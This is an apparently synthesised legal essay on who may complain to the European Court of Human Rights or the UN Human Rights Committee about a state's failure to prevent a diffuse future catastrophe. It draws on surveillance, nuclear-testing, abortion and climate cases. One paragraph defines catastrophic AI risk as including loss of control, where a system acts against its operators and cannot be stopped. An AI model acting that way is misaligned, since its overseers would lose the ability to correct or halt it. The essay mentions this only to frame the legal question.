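# Who can challenge a state for failing to prevent a catastrophic future risk: victim status and standing in human rights law

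## The complaint bodies, the rights invoked and the problem of a risk shared by everyone

To have victim status in international human rights law, a person who complains about a state must be personally affected, directly, indirectly or potentially, by the alleged violation. Standing, or *locus standi*, is the right to bring a case, which for an association means the right to bring one on behalf of other people. These conditions are usually easy to apply when police have beaten a prisoner or an official has opened someone's letter, but they are hard to apply to a disaster that may never happen and would affect the whole population if it did. Judges have faced this problem mostly in cases about climate change, pollution and nuclear installations. Anyone who complained that a state was failing to guard against a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence would face it too.

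The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the UN Human Rights Committee in Geneva have made most of the law on the subject.

### The European Convention and its Court

The Strasbourg Court applies the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950). The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and a state that leaves it also leaves the Convention. Two of the Convention's rights matter most here. Article 2 begins "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law", and no government may suspend it in an emergency, except for deaths from lawful acts of war. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. People worried about their environment often invoke it alongside Article 2, because the Court reads it to cover health and well-being and does not require applicants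 to prove a danger of death.

The judges consider those rights only if a complaint satisfies the articles about access. Under Article 1, states owe the rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", which normally means everyone on their territory. Article 34 allows individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations to apply to the Court if they claim to be victims of a violation themselves. An association can therefore apply, but on the plain wording only about a wrong done to the association. Article 35 requires applicants to exhaust domestic remedies first, by taking the complaint through the national courts, and then to apply within four months of the final national decision. The Court also rejects applications that are anonymous, that repeat a matter already examined, or that it finds manifestly ill-founded. Unless respect for human rights requires it to examine the case, it can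 also refuse an applicant who "has not suffered a significant disadvantage", wording that fits awkwardly with a complaint about the future because it refers to harm already suffered.

A final judgment binds the losing state. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member governments, supervises the state's response.

### The Covenant, its Committee and the Optional Protocol

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1966, protects many of the same rights at the global level. Article 6 protects life, and Article 17 protects privacy, family and home. The Human Rights Committee, a body of eighteen independent experts, reviews states' reports on their own compliance.

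The Committee can hear complaints from individuals only under a separate treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), usually called the first Optional Protocol. Under Article 1, a complaint against a state must come from "individuals subject to its jurisdiction who claim to be victims", and the Committee cannot receive complaints against a state that has not joined the Protocol. Unlike the European Convention, the Protocol does not mention non-governmental organisations. It too requires complainants to exhaust domestic remedies, unless those remedies take unreasonably long. The Committee sends its "views" to the state and the complainant, but these are weaker than a judgment because the Protocol does not commit the state to abide by them.

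A person cannot pursue the same complaint before the Committee and another international body at the same time. The depositary's record for the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* includes reservations that go further. Those made by France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden, among others, bar the Committee from considering a matter that another international procedure has already examined. The order of complaints can therefore matter, because someone who loses at the European Court of Human Rights may be unable to go to the Committee afterwards.

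### What an admissibility decision settles

Both bodies rule on admissibility, the preliminary conditions of a complaint, before they rule on the merits, meaning whether the state broke the treaty. A finding of inadmissibility ends the complaint, normally without a ruling on the state's conduct. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, a summary of three rulings from April 2024, describes two such findings. Damien Carême, a former mayor of the French town of Grande-Synthe, complained that France was doing too little about global warming. The Court held that he was not a victim, so it never decided whether France was doing enough. In *Duarte Agostinho*, a complaint against Portugal and 32 other states, the applicants lost against the 32 on jurisdiction and against Portugal because they had not tried the Portuguese courts. The requirement to try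 national courts first has no bearing on whether a grievance is sound.

An applicant who gets past admissibility must still argue the merits, but the two stages overlap. Judges have to look at an application's substance to decide whether it is manifestly ill-founded, and Article 35 lets the Court reject a case as inadmissible at any stage, even after full argument.

That chance can be valuable. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026) gives the session-by-session figures that Ivan Šimonović, the Committee's rapporteur, presented in March 2026. Over two sessions combined, the Committee decided 72 individual complaints on the merits and found violations in 71. It declared another 16 inadmissible and discontinued 43. Weak cases will often have dropped out before the merits, so the ratio is a poor guide to how an unusual complaint would fare, but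 it does explain why a government facing one would put much of its effort into contesting admissibility. Šimonović also reported that the Committee had lost its autumn 2025 session because of the UN's shortage of money, and that it could not carry out its mandate in full without better funding.

### Which states accept which procedure

By the same March 2026 count, 175 states were parties to the Covenant and 116 to the Optional Protocol. The United States, China and the United Kingdom, whose positions matter most for AI because leading developers have their headquarters there, have not joined the Protocol. The table compares them with some states that have made other choices.

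| State | Covenant | Optional Protocol | European Convention | Where an individual can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party | No | No | Neither body |
| China | Signed, not ratified | No | No | Neither body |
| United Kingdom | Party | No | Party | Strasbourg |
| Switzerland | Party | No | Party | Strasbourg |
| France | Party | Party | Party | Strasbourg or Geneva |
| Canada, South Korea | Party | Party | No | Geneva |

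As of December 2025, China had not ratified even the Covenant, though it had signed it, according to an online encyclopedia's entry on the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. Only parties to the Covenant can join the Protocol, so China would have to ratify the Covenant and join the Protocol before anyone could bring a complaint against it in Geneva.

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's statement *United Nations Human Rights Body Calls Out U.S. Failure to Comply*. It is therefore bound by the Covenant, but individuals cannot bring complaints against it to the UN Human Rights Committee. In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023), the Committee asked the country to consider joining the Optional Protocols. It also regretted the US view that the Covenant does not protect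 people who are under US jurisdiction but outside US territory. If that view is right, someone in Lisbon or Nairobi has no claim against the United States under the Covenant, even if an American system harms them.

The United Kingdom has not joined the Protocol. James Dowler of the Ministry of Justice, who led the British delegation before the UN Human Rights Committee in March 2024, argued that ratification was unnecessary for now because people in the United Kingdom could already apply to the European Court (UN Geneva, 2024). The Committee asked the government to reconsider. A person who wants to complain internationally about British inaction on AI currently depends on the European Court's rules about victims and cannot use the Committee's instead.

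States can also withdraw their consent. A party to the European Convention may leave on six months' notice once it has been a party for five years, and a party to the Optional Protocol may leave at any time on three months' notice.

### Positive obligations

A complaint that a state has done too little must rest on a duty to act, which lawyers call a positive obligation, as opposed to the duty not to infringe a right. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) divides the positive obligation under Article 2 into two parts. The state must have a regulatory framework that protects life, and in some circumstances it must take preventive operational measures, meaning practical steps against a particular danger. Both parts can apply to private as well as public activities. The Court has found positive obligations in cases about hospitals,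 industrial disasters, road safety and unexploded ammunition. The Court's Registry prepared the guide, which does not bind the judges.

The best-known test, from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), concerns threats from criminals. The authorities breach Article 2 if they knew or ought to have known at the time of a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified individuals, and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The Court does not interpret this duty to impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and a state that took appropriate measures is not in breach merely because they failed.

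The Court does not always require a threat to an "identified individual", a requirement that would seem to rule out any claim about a danger to everybody. In certain settings it accepts a duty to protect society in general, for instance from convicts on prison leave, as in *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002). *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) arose from a school shooting. The police had left a gun with a student whose internet posts contained no specific threat but cast doubt on his fitness to own one. The Court reasoned that firearms carry such a high inherent risk to life that the state must rigorously apply safeguards against their misuse. In these cases, though, people had already been killed. No one could have said before the school shooting which pupils were in danger, but afterwards there were bereaved families to bring the case.

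When no harm has yet occurred, the Court has looked for a danger directed at a particular person. For example, it examined complaints from a family whom the Hungarian authorities had excluded from a witness protection programme and from a man whose attacker had tried to break down his door with an axe. For climate complaints under Article 2, it requires a "real and imminent" risk, which it explains as a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable" threat to the life of a specific applicant. The threat must also have some closeness, in substance and in time, to the harm complained of.

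None of this law is specific to the climate. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, part of a handbook on human rights and AI, explains that positive obligations may require states to assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights and mitigate those they identify. This duty can apply even when the threat comes from a private company. The handbook also cites the Court's remark in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies bears a "special responsibility" for balancing their benefits against rights. That case concerned police retention of fingerprints and DNA, not a threat of mass death, so the remark supports a duty of care over new technology but doesn't establish how far that duty extends.

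### A risk that singles out no one

A diffuse future risk is a risk of future harm to a whole population rather than to identifiable people. Catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI systems cause deaths on a very large scale through misuse or loss of control, is a pure example. Misuse would include using a system to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. People who live near a nuclear power station are more exposed to an accident there, and heatwaves kill the old more often than the young, but it is much harder to identify who is most exposed to an AI catastrophe.

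The difficulty for a would-be complainant runs as follows:

1. Article 34 of the Convention and Article 1 of the Optional Protocol admit only people who claim to be victims, and a victim must be personally affected.
2. A diffuse future risk affects everybody alike. Whatever an applicant proves about her own danger is equally true of the person next door.
3. If that shared danger is enough, everyone in the country may complain. If she has to show something more, no one may.

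The first outcome comes close to allowing an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought in the public interest by someone not personally affected, which the Convention excludes. Any resident who disliked a government's policy on energy, vaccines or software could ask the Strasbourg court to review it. The second would let families living near one leaking factory apply but not a nation under a graver threat, so a state would become safer from complaint as it endangered more people. Waiting for the harm, as the families in *Kotilainen* had to, doesn't solve the problem either if the harm might leave few people to bring a case and no working court to hear it.

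The second step is open to challenge. A danger that affects everyone can still affect each person individually. If a government let poison into a country's entire water supply, each person who drank it would be a victim in the ordinary sense, and neither treaty requires an applicant to be worse off than her compatriots. A diffuse future risk is difficult because it is uncertain as well as universal. The applicant can show the judges only a probability of harm, not an illness or injury, and the evidence for that probability is mostly about the population rather than about her.

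Human rights law has addressed this problem in three ways. The first is to set a higher threshold for individuals, so that only those in much greater danger than the general public qualify. The second is to let representatives complain for people who could not do so themselves. A Swiss association succeeded this way in the climate case *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen*, although the Court rejected the complaints of four individual women. The third is a claim by another state. Article 33 of the Convention, which does not use the word "victim", allows any party to refer "any alleged breach" by another party to the Court.

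## Potential victims at the European Court of Human Rights

The families in *Kotilainen* could apply to Strasbourg because people had already died. Whether anyone can apply sooner depends on the word "victim" in Article 34, which the Court reads fairly widely. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 34 Potential victims* (2026), a summary of the case law by the Court's Registry, lists three kinds:

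- **Direct victims** are people whom the violation itself affects.
- **Indirect victims** are people whom it affects through someone else, typically the close relatives of a person who has died.
- **Potential victims** claim either that a general measure affects them although nobody has applied it to them, or that they are at risk of a future violation.

In every case there must be a sufficiently direct link between the applicant and the harm, past or future.

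A person can be a direct victim of a state measure aimed at someone else. In *M.A. and Others v. France* (2023), people who sold sex challenged a law that punished those who paid for it. The Court accepted the applicants as direct victims because the law pushed them into working alone and out of sight, where they faced greater risks.

### Why the Convention excludes actio popularis

The Court normally decides whether the way a state applied a law to an applicant, or the way the law affected them, violated their rights. It does not normally review laws in the abstract, so an applicant cannot challenge a law or practice merely because it appears to breach the Convention.

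In *Dimitras and Others v. Greece* (2017), the Court held that being a Greek citizen with a vote was not enough to complain about a Greek law that stopped the publication of opinion polls. In *Ligue des musulmans de Suisse and Others v. Switzerland* (2011), the applicants objected to the Swiss ban on building minarets. The Court dismissed their fears as "simple conjectures" because they had not said that they meant to build a minaret, or that the applicant association had lost members or prestige because of the ban.

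The exclusion rests partly on the Convention's text. The European Commission of Human Rights, which filtered complaints for the Court until the late 1990s, set out the argument in *Tauira and 18 Others v. France*, a 1995 decision on French nuclear tests. It reasoned from the words "victim" and "violation", and from the duty to exhaust domestic remedies, that the drafters had designed a procedure for wrongs already done. The Convention also provided only for compensation, which presupposes a loss. The argument has merit but is not conclusive, since a person can be the victim of a threat, and national courts can stop a danger as well as compensate for an injury. The Court itself says that it does not apply the victim requirement in a "rigid, mechanical and inflexible way", and it has been most flexible in cases on potential victims.

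### People whom a general law affects now

A person can complain about a law that has not been enforced against her if she belongs to a class of people who risk being directly affected by it, or if she must either change her behaviour or risk prosecution.

*Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981) is the standard example of the second situation. The law in Northern Ireland made sexual acts between men a crime, even in private and with consent. Nobody had prosecuted Jeffrey Dudgeon, but as a gay man he had to either abstain or become liable to prosecution. The Court held that this choice already affected him. In *Norris v. Ireland* (1988), the Court went further and accepted David Norris as a victim even though his risk of prosecution was minimal. The prosecuting authorities had no stated policy of leaving the law unenforced and could start using it again at any time. A complaint fails, however,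 if there is no risk of prosecution.

Applicants in this position need little proof. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a woman challenged the ban on full-face veils in public. The Court accepted her own statements as sufficient and did not require her to prove that she was a practising Muslim or that her faith obliged her to wear the veil.

In *Burden v. the United Kingdom* (2008), two sisters who lived together challenged an inheritance tax that neither yet owed. Each had left everything to the other in her will, and when one died, the survivor would have to pay the tax because sisters did not qualify for an exemption. The Court accepted them as victims because their ages, their wills and the value of their property showed a real risk that one of them would have to pay a substantial sum "in the not too distant future".

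Applicants are more likely to succeed when the harm depends on fewer uncertain events. The sisters succeeded because one of them was bound to die before the other (barring an accident that killed both), and the tax law would then apply automatically. In *Willis v. the United Kingdom* (2002), by contrast, a man complained that he would one day be refused a widow's pension because of his sex. The Court called the risk hypothetical because it was not certain that he would meet the other conditions for the pension when the time came. In *Shortall and Others v. Ireland* (2021), people who objected to the religious oath required of an Irish president lost because they had not shown any realistic prospect of holding the office.

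### Secret surveillance and the user of a telephone

In surveillance cases the Court has accepted much larger classes of people. *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978) concerned a law that allowed the authorities to open people's mail and listen to their calls, and those people might never find out. The applicants could not show that anyone had spied on them. The Court reasoned that if it required such proof, secrecy would make the surveillance unchallengeable, and the right to private life could largely be "reduced to a nullity". It added that the "menace of surveillance" itself restricts free communication, even when nobody is listening. The law therefore directly affected all users and potential users of the German post and telephone.

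Later decisions diverged. In one group, including *Esbester v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the Commission and the Court refused to extend *Klass* to everyone who feared that the security services had a file on them, and required a "reasonable likelihood" that the services had collected information about the applicant. In another group, the mere existence of the surveillance system was enough. Woods (2015) points out in *ECtHR case report and comment Roman Zakharov v Russia Grand Chamber* that the government could rely on the first group and the applicant on the second.

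The case in which the Court reconciled them is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Roman Zakharov was the editor-in-chief of a publishing company and chaired the St Petersburg branch of a foundation that monitored press freedom. He complained that Russian law let the security services intercept anyone's mobile calls through equipment that operators had to install. The government replied that nobody had ever tapped his phone, that he was not suspected of any crime, and that his documents concerned other people. The Court decided that a person can be the victim of the mere existence of secret surveillance, or of a law permitting it, on two conditions:

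1. **Scope of the law.** It must be possible for the law to affect the applicant. Either he belongs to a group that the law targets, or the law affects all users of a communication service because the authorities can intercept anyone's messages.
2. **Remedies at home.** The Court looks at what a person who suspects surveillance can do about it in the national system. If there is no effective remedy, he need not show any risk that the authorities have spied on him. If there is one, he must show that his personal situation puts him potentially at risk.

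Woods describes the result as a "decision matrix". If the authorities in a country can tap any phone and nobody can effectively challenge it, a retired teacher with a mobile phone and no connection to politics or crime is a victim. If the country offers an effective remedy, she probably is not, although a journalist with confidential sources might still qualify.

In Zakharov's case the Court found that the law directly affected everyone who used a Russian mobile network, and that Russia offered no effective remedy. He therefore did not have to prove that his work exposed him to surveillance, and any other customer of those networks could have made the same complaint. This conclusion depended on a detailed examination of the Russian remedies, which the Court carried out later in the judgment when it considered whether the law was compatible with the Convention, so it became hard to separate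 who may complain from whether the complaint was justified.

The judges were evidently not concerned about the number of possible applicants. They still described the case as an exception to the rule against challenging laws in the abstract, but the exception covered a large part of the Russian population.

### People whom harm may reach later

The other kind of potential victim complains of a violation that has not yet happened. In principle, the Court examines violations only after they have occurred, and nobody can use an individual application to prevent one. It makes exceptions in "highly exceptional circumstances", when an applicant produces "reasonable and convincing evidence", not just suspicion or conjecture, that a violation is likely to affect her personally.

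The most important exception is *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), which predates this wording. The British government had ordered the extradition of Jens Soering to the United States, where he faced a murder charge and possibly years on death row. He was still in Britain, and the treatment he feared would have taken place outside Europe. The Court let him complain in advance because the suffering he risked was serious and irreparable, and the ban on inhuman treatment would have given him little protection after extradition. In such cases, courts now examine whether the person faces a "real risk" of ill-treatment in the receiving country.

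That reasoning could apply well beyond extradition, since death is as irreparable as the suffering Soering faced on death row. But Soering had a stronger claim to victim status than people who share a danger, because a government had made a decision about him individually and one further official act would have put him in danger. The Court has been strict on this point and does not treat a person as a victim if the authorities have refused his extradition or his deportation order has lost its legal effect, even if he fears that they will change their minds.

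The evidence test comes from *Tauira*. On 13 June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would end its moratorium on nuclear testing with a new series of tests in the South Pacific. Nineteen residents of French Polynesia complained that the tests would violate their rights to life, private life and property, and their protection from inhuman treatment. Some had worked on Mururoa, the atoll where France held the tests, and some reported illnesses such as paralysis and hair loss. The residents submitted scientific reports that the tests would increase the danger of radioactive contamination, and France submitted reports disputing this.

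The Commission rejected the complaint in December 1995. Kley-Struller (1997), in *Noel Narvii Tauira und 18 Andere c. Frankreich*, translated its reasons into German and commented on them. The Commission accepted that a future risk can, exceptionally, make someone a victim, citing extradition as an example. But it held that pointing to the inherent risks of nuclear energy was not enough, because many human activities create risks. The applicants had to make an arguable and detailed case that the authorities' precautions were inadequate and that this made harm probable enough to count as a violation. The consequences also could not be too remote.

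On the evidence, the applicants failed for several separate reasons:

- **Precautions.** France had moved its tests underground after 1975, which both sides agreed had greatly reduced the risk of contamination. The only undisputed accident in an underground test dated from 1979, when a charge went off at a shallower depth than planned. The Commission did not think this showed that France had neglected safety.
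- **Collapse of the atoll.** The applicants feared that earlier explosions had weakened the atoll and that further ones would break it apart. Scientists disagreed so sharply about this that the Commission would not let the applicants rely on it.
- **Illness.** The Commission found no hospital records, diagnoses or decisions on disability claims that established the applicants' health problems. The applicants alleged that the authorities had denied them access to their medical files, but it found no support for that either.
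- **Distance.** Those who had never worked on Mururoa and had suffered no damage to property lived more than 1,000 km away. They feared contamination through migrating fish, and the Commission considered that too remote.

Kley-Struller blames the applicants for much of this. He thought their complaint was politically motivated and relied too much on general reports and magazine articles. He regretted the outcome because he believed that nuclear tests on Mururoa could in principle violate the rights they invoked. Better medical files would have helped the former workers, whose complaint was partly about past exposure, but such files could not show whether the atoll would break apart. On that issue the Commission refused to choose between the experts and counted their disagreement against the applicants, who bore the burden of proof. Anyone who complains of a danger that scientists still dispute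 faces the same obstacle.

### Women of child-bearing age

The two kinds of potential victim are sometimes hard to tell apart, and an applicant can lose because the Court treats her as the wrong kind. In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Court struck down the provision that allowed abortion where the foetus was severely and irreversibly damaged or had an incurable life-threatening disease. A Polish campaign group published a partly completed application form online and encouraged women to send it to Strasbourg. More than 1,000 women have applied, according to *European Court of Human Rights Issues New Ruling Against Poland*, published by the Center for Reproductive Rights, which intervened in several of the cases in support of abortion rights.

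In *A.M. and Others v. Poland* (2023), the applicants relied on *Norris*, *Burden* and similar cases to argue that the ruling affected every woman of child-bearing age, because each now had to take it into account when deciding whether to have a child. The government replied that the ruling could affect them only if they became pregnant and doctors then found a severe abnormality in the foetus, both of which were uncertain. It called the applications an *actio popularis*.

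The Court required more than membership of the class. It applied the "reasonable and convincing evidence" test to the applicants' circumstances. Some said they had medical conditions that raised the risk of foetal malformation but submitted no medical evidence. Those who were pregnant when they applied had not shown any abnormality or any higher risk of one. Others said only that they were planning a pregnancy and that the ruling had caused them stress and anguish. The Court found the consequences for them "too remote and abstract" and declared the applications inadmissible.

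Two earlier cases are in tension with this. *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992) concerned an injunction that stopped two organisations from telling women about abortion services abroad. The Court accepted two individual women who had joined the application as victims because they belonged to a class of women of child-bearing age whom the injunction might harm. *Kosaitė-Čypienė and Others v. Lithuania* (2019) concerned a law that discouraged health professionals from assisting home births. One applicant was not pregnant when she applied, but the Court accepted her as a victim because she was a woman of child-bearing age.

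One can reconcile the cases by counting the uncertain events that must happen before a measure affects the applicant, as in *Burden* and *Willis*. The Irish injunction cut off information that a woman might want whether or not she was pregnant. The Lithuanian restriction would matter to any woman who became pregnant and wanted a home birth. The Polish ruling would matter only if a woman became pregnant and the pregnancy went badly wrong. But this is a difference of degree, and the applicant in the Lithuanian case did not have to prove that a pregnancy was likely.

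The presence of other applicants may also have affected these decisions. In *Open Door*, the injunction already bound the two applicant organisations, and in *Kosaitė-Čypienė*, the law had already left one applicant to give birth at home without qualified help. The Court was going to examine both restrictions anyway, so admitting someone not yet affected by them made little difference. None of the applicants in *A.M.* had already been affected, and a decision in their favour would have allowed every Polish woman of child-bearing age to bring a case.

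A later Polish case, *Case of A.R. v. Poland* (2025), shows what was missing. The applicant had used the same form, but she was fifteen weeks pregnant when the Constitutional Court ruled, and two weeks later tests confirmed that the foetus had trisomy 18, a genetic disorder. She travelled to the Netherlands for an abortion because she feared that the ruling would take effect before she could complete the steps for a legal one in Poland. The ruling was not yet in force, but the European Court held that the prolonged uncertainty had interfered with her private life and that the interference was not "in accordance with the law".

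### Why everyone may complain of surveillance but not of a shared danger

Zakharov could complain even though nothing distinguished him from any other owner of a Russian mobile phone, while the Polynesians and the Polish women could not. The number of people in the same position does not explain the difference, although the Court has since refused to let a "class of people" complain about climate change partly because the class would include virtually everyone.

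A better explanation combines three features of the surveillance cases. First, the state has already created a system that restricts people's freedom to communicate today, so the Court does not have to predict a violation. Second, the system is secret, so an applicant who waited for proof might wait forever, whereas someone who falls ill or loses her home will usually know it. Third, no national court can give the applicant an effective remedy, so if the Court rejected her application, nobody would review the system. In *Tauira*, by contrast, the Commission would have had to predict an accident, and anyone the tests harmed could in theory have applied later with evidence.

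This explanation's weak point is its assumption that dangers, unlike surveillance, are visible. Radiation is invisible too, and a government that runs nuclear tests controls most of the measurements. *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence*, a study of the French tests, argues that the authorities deliberately created or tolerated gaps in the information, and that these gaps still hinder people who seek redress. A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, calls on France to release radiation data that are still classified and to change its rules on proving that radiation caused a particular illness. If these accounts are right, the islanders were in much the same position as the applicants in *Klass*, because the state was keeping from them the evidence they needed to prove their personal exposure.

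The first feature is also open to doubt. France's decision to resume testing was an existing measure in 1995, as the Polish ruling was in 2020, and both changed how people felt and perhaps how they lived. The Court treats the fear of being overheard as an interference in itself, but it did not treat the Polish women's anguish that way. The difference has some basis, because Article 8 expressly protects correspondence and people who fear being overheard stop saying things. Still, putting off having a child because of the law changes a woman's life at least as much as being careful on the telephone would.

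Secrecy justifies asking for less proof from people whom the state has prevented from obtaining it, but not admitting everyone who fears a hidden danger. *Esbester* adopted this compromise by accepting a reasonable likelihood as enough. So far the Court has applied its surveillance rules only to surveillance. In *Casarini v. Italy* (2024), a man complained that the authorities had failed to protect his personal data in a tax database from misuse. The Court refused to apply the *Zakharov* conditions because it did not consider his situation comparable with secret surveillance. His complaint, like most complaints about a future catastrophe, was that the state had done too little to guard against a danger.

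## The high-intensity exposure test for individuals

Heatwaves are most dangerous to older people. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, decided on 9 April 2024, a Grand Chamber of seventeen judges at the European Court of Human Rights considered whether this makes them victims of a state that does too little about global warming. An association of older women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was cutting its greenhouse gas emissions too slowly to protect their lives under Article 2, or their health and private lives under Article 8. The association won, but the Court declared the four women's own complaints inadmissible under a new test it had devised for individuals in climate cases.

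### The women, their evidence and the Swiss courts

The association is a non-profit with more than 2,000 members, all women living in Switzerland. Their average age is 73, and nearly 650 are 75 or older. The four individual applicants described how heat affected them and submitted certificates from their doctors.

| Applicant | What she reported | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Schaub, born 1931, died during the proceedings | Collapsed in the heat more than once and went to hospital after one collapse; stayed indoors most of the day; suffered painful gout that worsened on hot days | A pacemaker; a collapse in her doctor's waiting room on a warm day in August 2015 |
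| Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon, born 1937 | Stayed at home on very hot days with the blinds down and the air conditioning on; adjusted her medication to her blood pressure; several times felt severely unwell | Cardiovascular disease; a doctor's opinion that her condition and medication were incompatible with heatwaves |
| Bruna Molinari, born 1941 | Could move about less during heatwaves because they aggravated her asthma and chronic lung disease | Certificates confirming this, one of which called a link with heatwaves caused by climate change highly probable |
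| Marie Budry, born 1942 | Lost all her energy in the heat; had not seen a doctor about it | Asthma |

In November 2016 the women and the association asked the Swiss government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. The environment department refused to consider the request because, in its view, they wanted general rules for the whole country and no individual legal position was at stake.

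The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal in November 2018 because it found that climate change did not affect them more closely than it affected the general public. It reasoned that women over 75 were one of many groups that warming would harm in different ways. Heat is worse in cities, small children are prone to dehydration, thawing permafrost makes rockslides more likely, and farming, forestry and winter tourism all suffer.

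In May 2020 the Federal Supreme Court also ruled against the women, but it focused on how severely they were affected. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits states to keeping warming "well below" 2°C. The judges did not expect the world to pass that limit soon, since at the current rate warming would reach 1.5°C only around 2040. They concluded that there was still time to act, that the women's rights were not yet affected with "sufficient intensity", and that people who wanted stricter climate policy should pursue it through politics. Neither court decided whether the association had standing.

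In Strasbourg the four women claimed to be both direct and potential victims. They argued that every heatwave already put them at greater risk of illness and death than the rest of the population, and that the risk would grow if Switzerland did not do its share to limit warming to 1.5°C. They relied on epidemiological data and on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC expected warming to reach 1.5°C by the early 2030s or sooner, when the women hoped still to be alive.

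### Why the Court refused to admit a class of people

The Court agreed with the women about most of the science, including that climate change had already increased illness and death, especially among vulnerable groups. It also accepted that a state's inaction could be legally connected to harm suffered by individuals. But it did not accept that the women could be potential victims simply as members of a class at risk. It held that, in the climate context, such a class "could cover virtually anybody". Everyone faces some risk from climate change and has a legitimate personal interest in reducing it.

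The Court was concerned that if it defined victims too broadly, people could use the courts to change general policy on energy, transport and taxation, which would upset the separation of powers. But it also saw that under too strict a test, a government's obvious failures might violate people's rights without anyone being able to bring a case before it. It noted that those whom climate change will affect most have little say in today's politics. The Court kept the conditions for individuals narrow and relied mainly on admitting associations to prevent such violations from going unchallenged.

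The new test covers complaints that a state has done too little to prevent or reduce a general danger. It doesn't apply to people who have already suffered a specific loss, as the applicants in *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012) had in a flood. Those applicants could rely on the ordinary rules about direct victims.

### The two conditions and the factors

An individual in a climate case must show that the state's failure affected her "personally and directly". For this she has to satisfy two conditions:

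1. **High intensity of exposure.** The harm or risk of harm that she faces because of the government's action or inaction must be significant in its level and severity.
2. **Pressing need for protection.** There must be a pressing need to protect her individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The Court calls the threshold "especially high". An applicant need not be ill already, since a risk can count as exposure. In deciding whether she meets the threshold, the judges consider local conditions and her individual circumstances, together with these factors:

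- **Nature and scope of the complaint**, meaning what she says the state failed to do and which rights she relies on.
- **Remoteness and probability.** The judges ask whether the effects have already begun and, if not, how far off and how likely they are.
- **Specific impact** on the applicant's own life, health or well-being.
- **Magnitude and duration** of the harmful effects.
- **Scope of the risk**, which may be localised or general. The Court was prepared to treat the Swiss complaint as localised, because it concerned heatwaves in the places where the women lived.
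- **Nature of the applicant's vulnerability**, for example a disease that heat makes worse.

The list is open-ended, and the European Court of Human Rights did not rank the factors or say how probable a future harm must be. Its factsheet *Climate change*, updated in February 2026, repeats the test unchanged.

### How the Court assessed each woman

The Court accepted that the women belonged to a group particularly susceptible to climate change. The IPCC had found with high confidence that older adults were among those at highest risk from heat, and the Swiss environment office had reached a similar conclusion. But each woman still had to show that her own situation met both conditions.

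The Court accepted that heatwaves had affected the quality of life of Schaub, Volkoff Peschon and Molinari. But it did not find that their exposure had, or would have at any relevant time, "a degree of intensity giving rise to a pressing need" for individual protection. None had a critical medical condition that heat might aggravate and that neither the adaptation measures available in Switzerland nor her own reasonable precautions could alleviate. They also had not shown the exceptional circumstances that a claim about future risk requires.

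Budry had the weakest evidence. The Court found that her statement was very general and described only the usual effects of heat on older women. She had a medical certificate for asthma but had never consulted a doctor about heatwaves, so the judges could not link the asthma to her complaint.

The reasoning about precautions is hard to reconcile with older cases. Jeffrey Dudgeon was a victim partly because the law forced him to choose between changing his behaviour and risking prosecution. Volkoff Peschon had also changed her behaviour, and said that from May to September the thermometer determined how she lived, but in her case the ability to adapt counted against her. Judge Tim Eicke, the only judge to write a separate opinion, offered a possible explanation. He pointed out that cases like Dudgeon's concern a state's duty not to interfere, whereas the Swiss women complained of a failure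 to act. Even if that distinction explains the different treatment, an applicant who manages her illness carefully still weakens her own case.

It is also unclear which measures count as protection. The women complained about mitigation (cutting emissions), and the Court found critical gaps in the Swiss mitigation rules when it examined the association's complaint. But when it considered whether the women needed protection, it looked at adaptation (ways of living with the heat). Kınık, in *The ECtHR’s Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases*, summarises the second condition as a need for protection "due to inadequate mitigation measures". The women would have had a much stronger case if the Court had applied the condition that way.

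Judging by the decision, a healthy twenty-year-old who worries about the climate of 2080 would almost certainly fail the test, because the harm is remote and she is not particularly vulnerable. A dialysis patient whose flat overheats every summer, and who can neither afford cooling nor move, would be a better candidate. But a cooling system would help her long before lower emissions could, so the judges might reply that her real complaint was about housing or health care.

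### Victim status and the right to private life

The Court often decides who is a victim as a separate preliminary question, but in *KlimaSeniorinnen* it considered this together with whether the right invoked applied.

Under Article 8, people who complain about their environment must normally show an actual and sufficiently severe interference with their private life, family life or home. The Court held that Article 8 includes a right to effective protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change on life, health, well-being and quality of life. The criteria for deciding whether an individual can rely on this right are essentially the same as those for victim status, so an individual who fails the high-intensity test also fails to show that her own Article 8 rights are at stake. For an association, the conditions of standing determine whether Article 8 applies. Article 8 therefore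 applied to the association's complaint on behalf of its members, even though none of the four members before the Court could rely on it herself.

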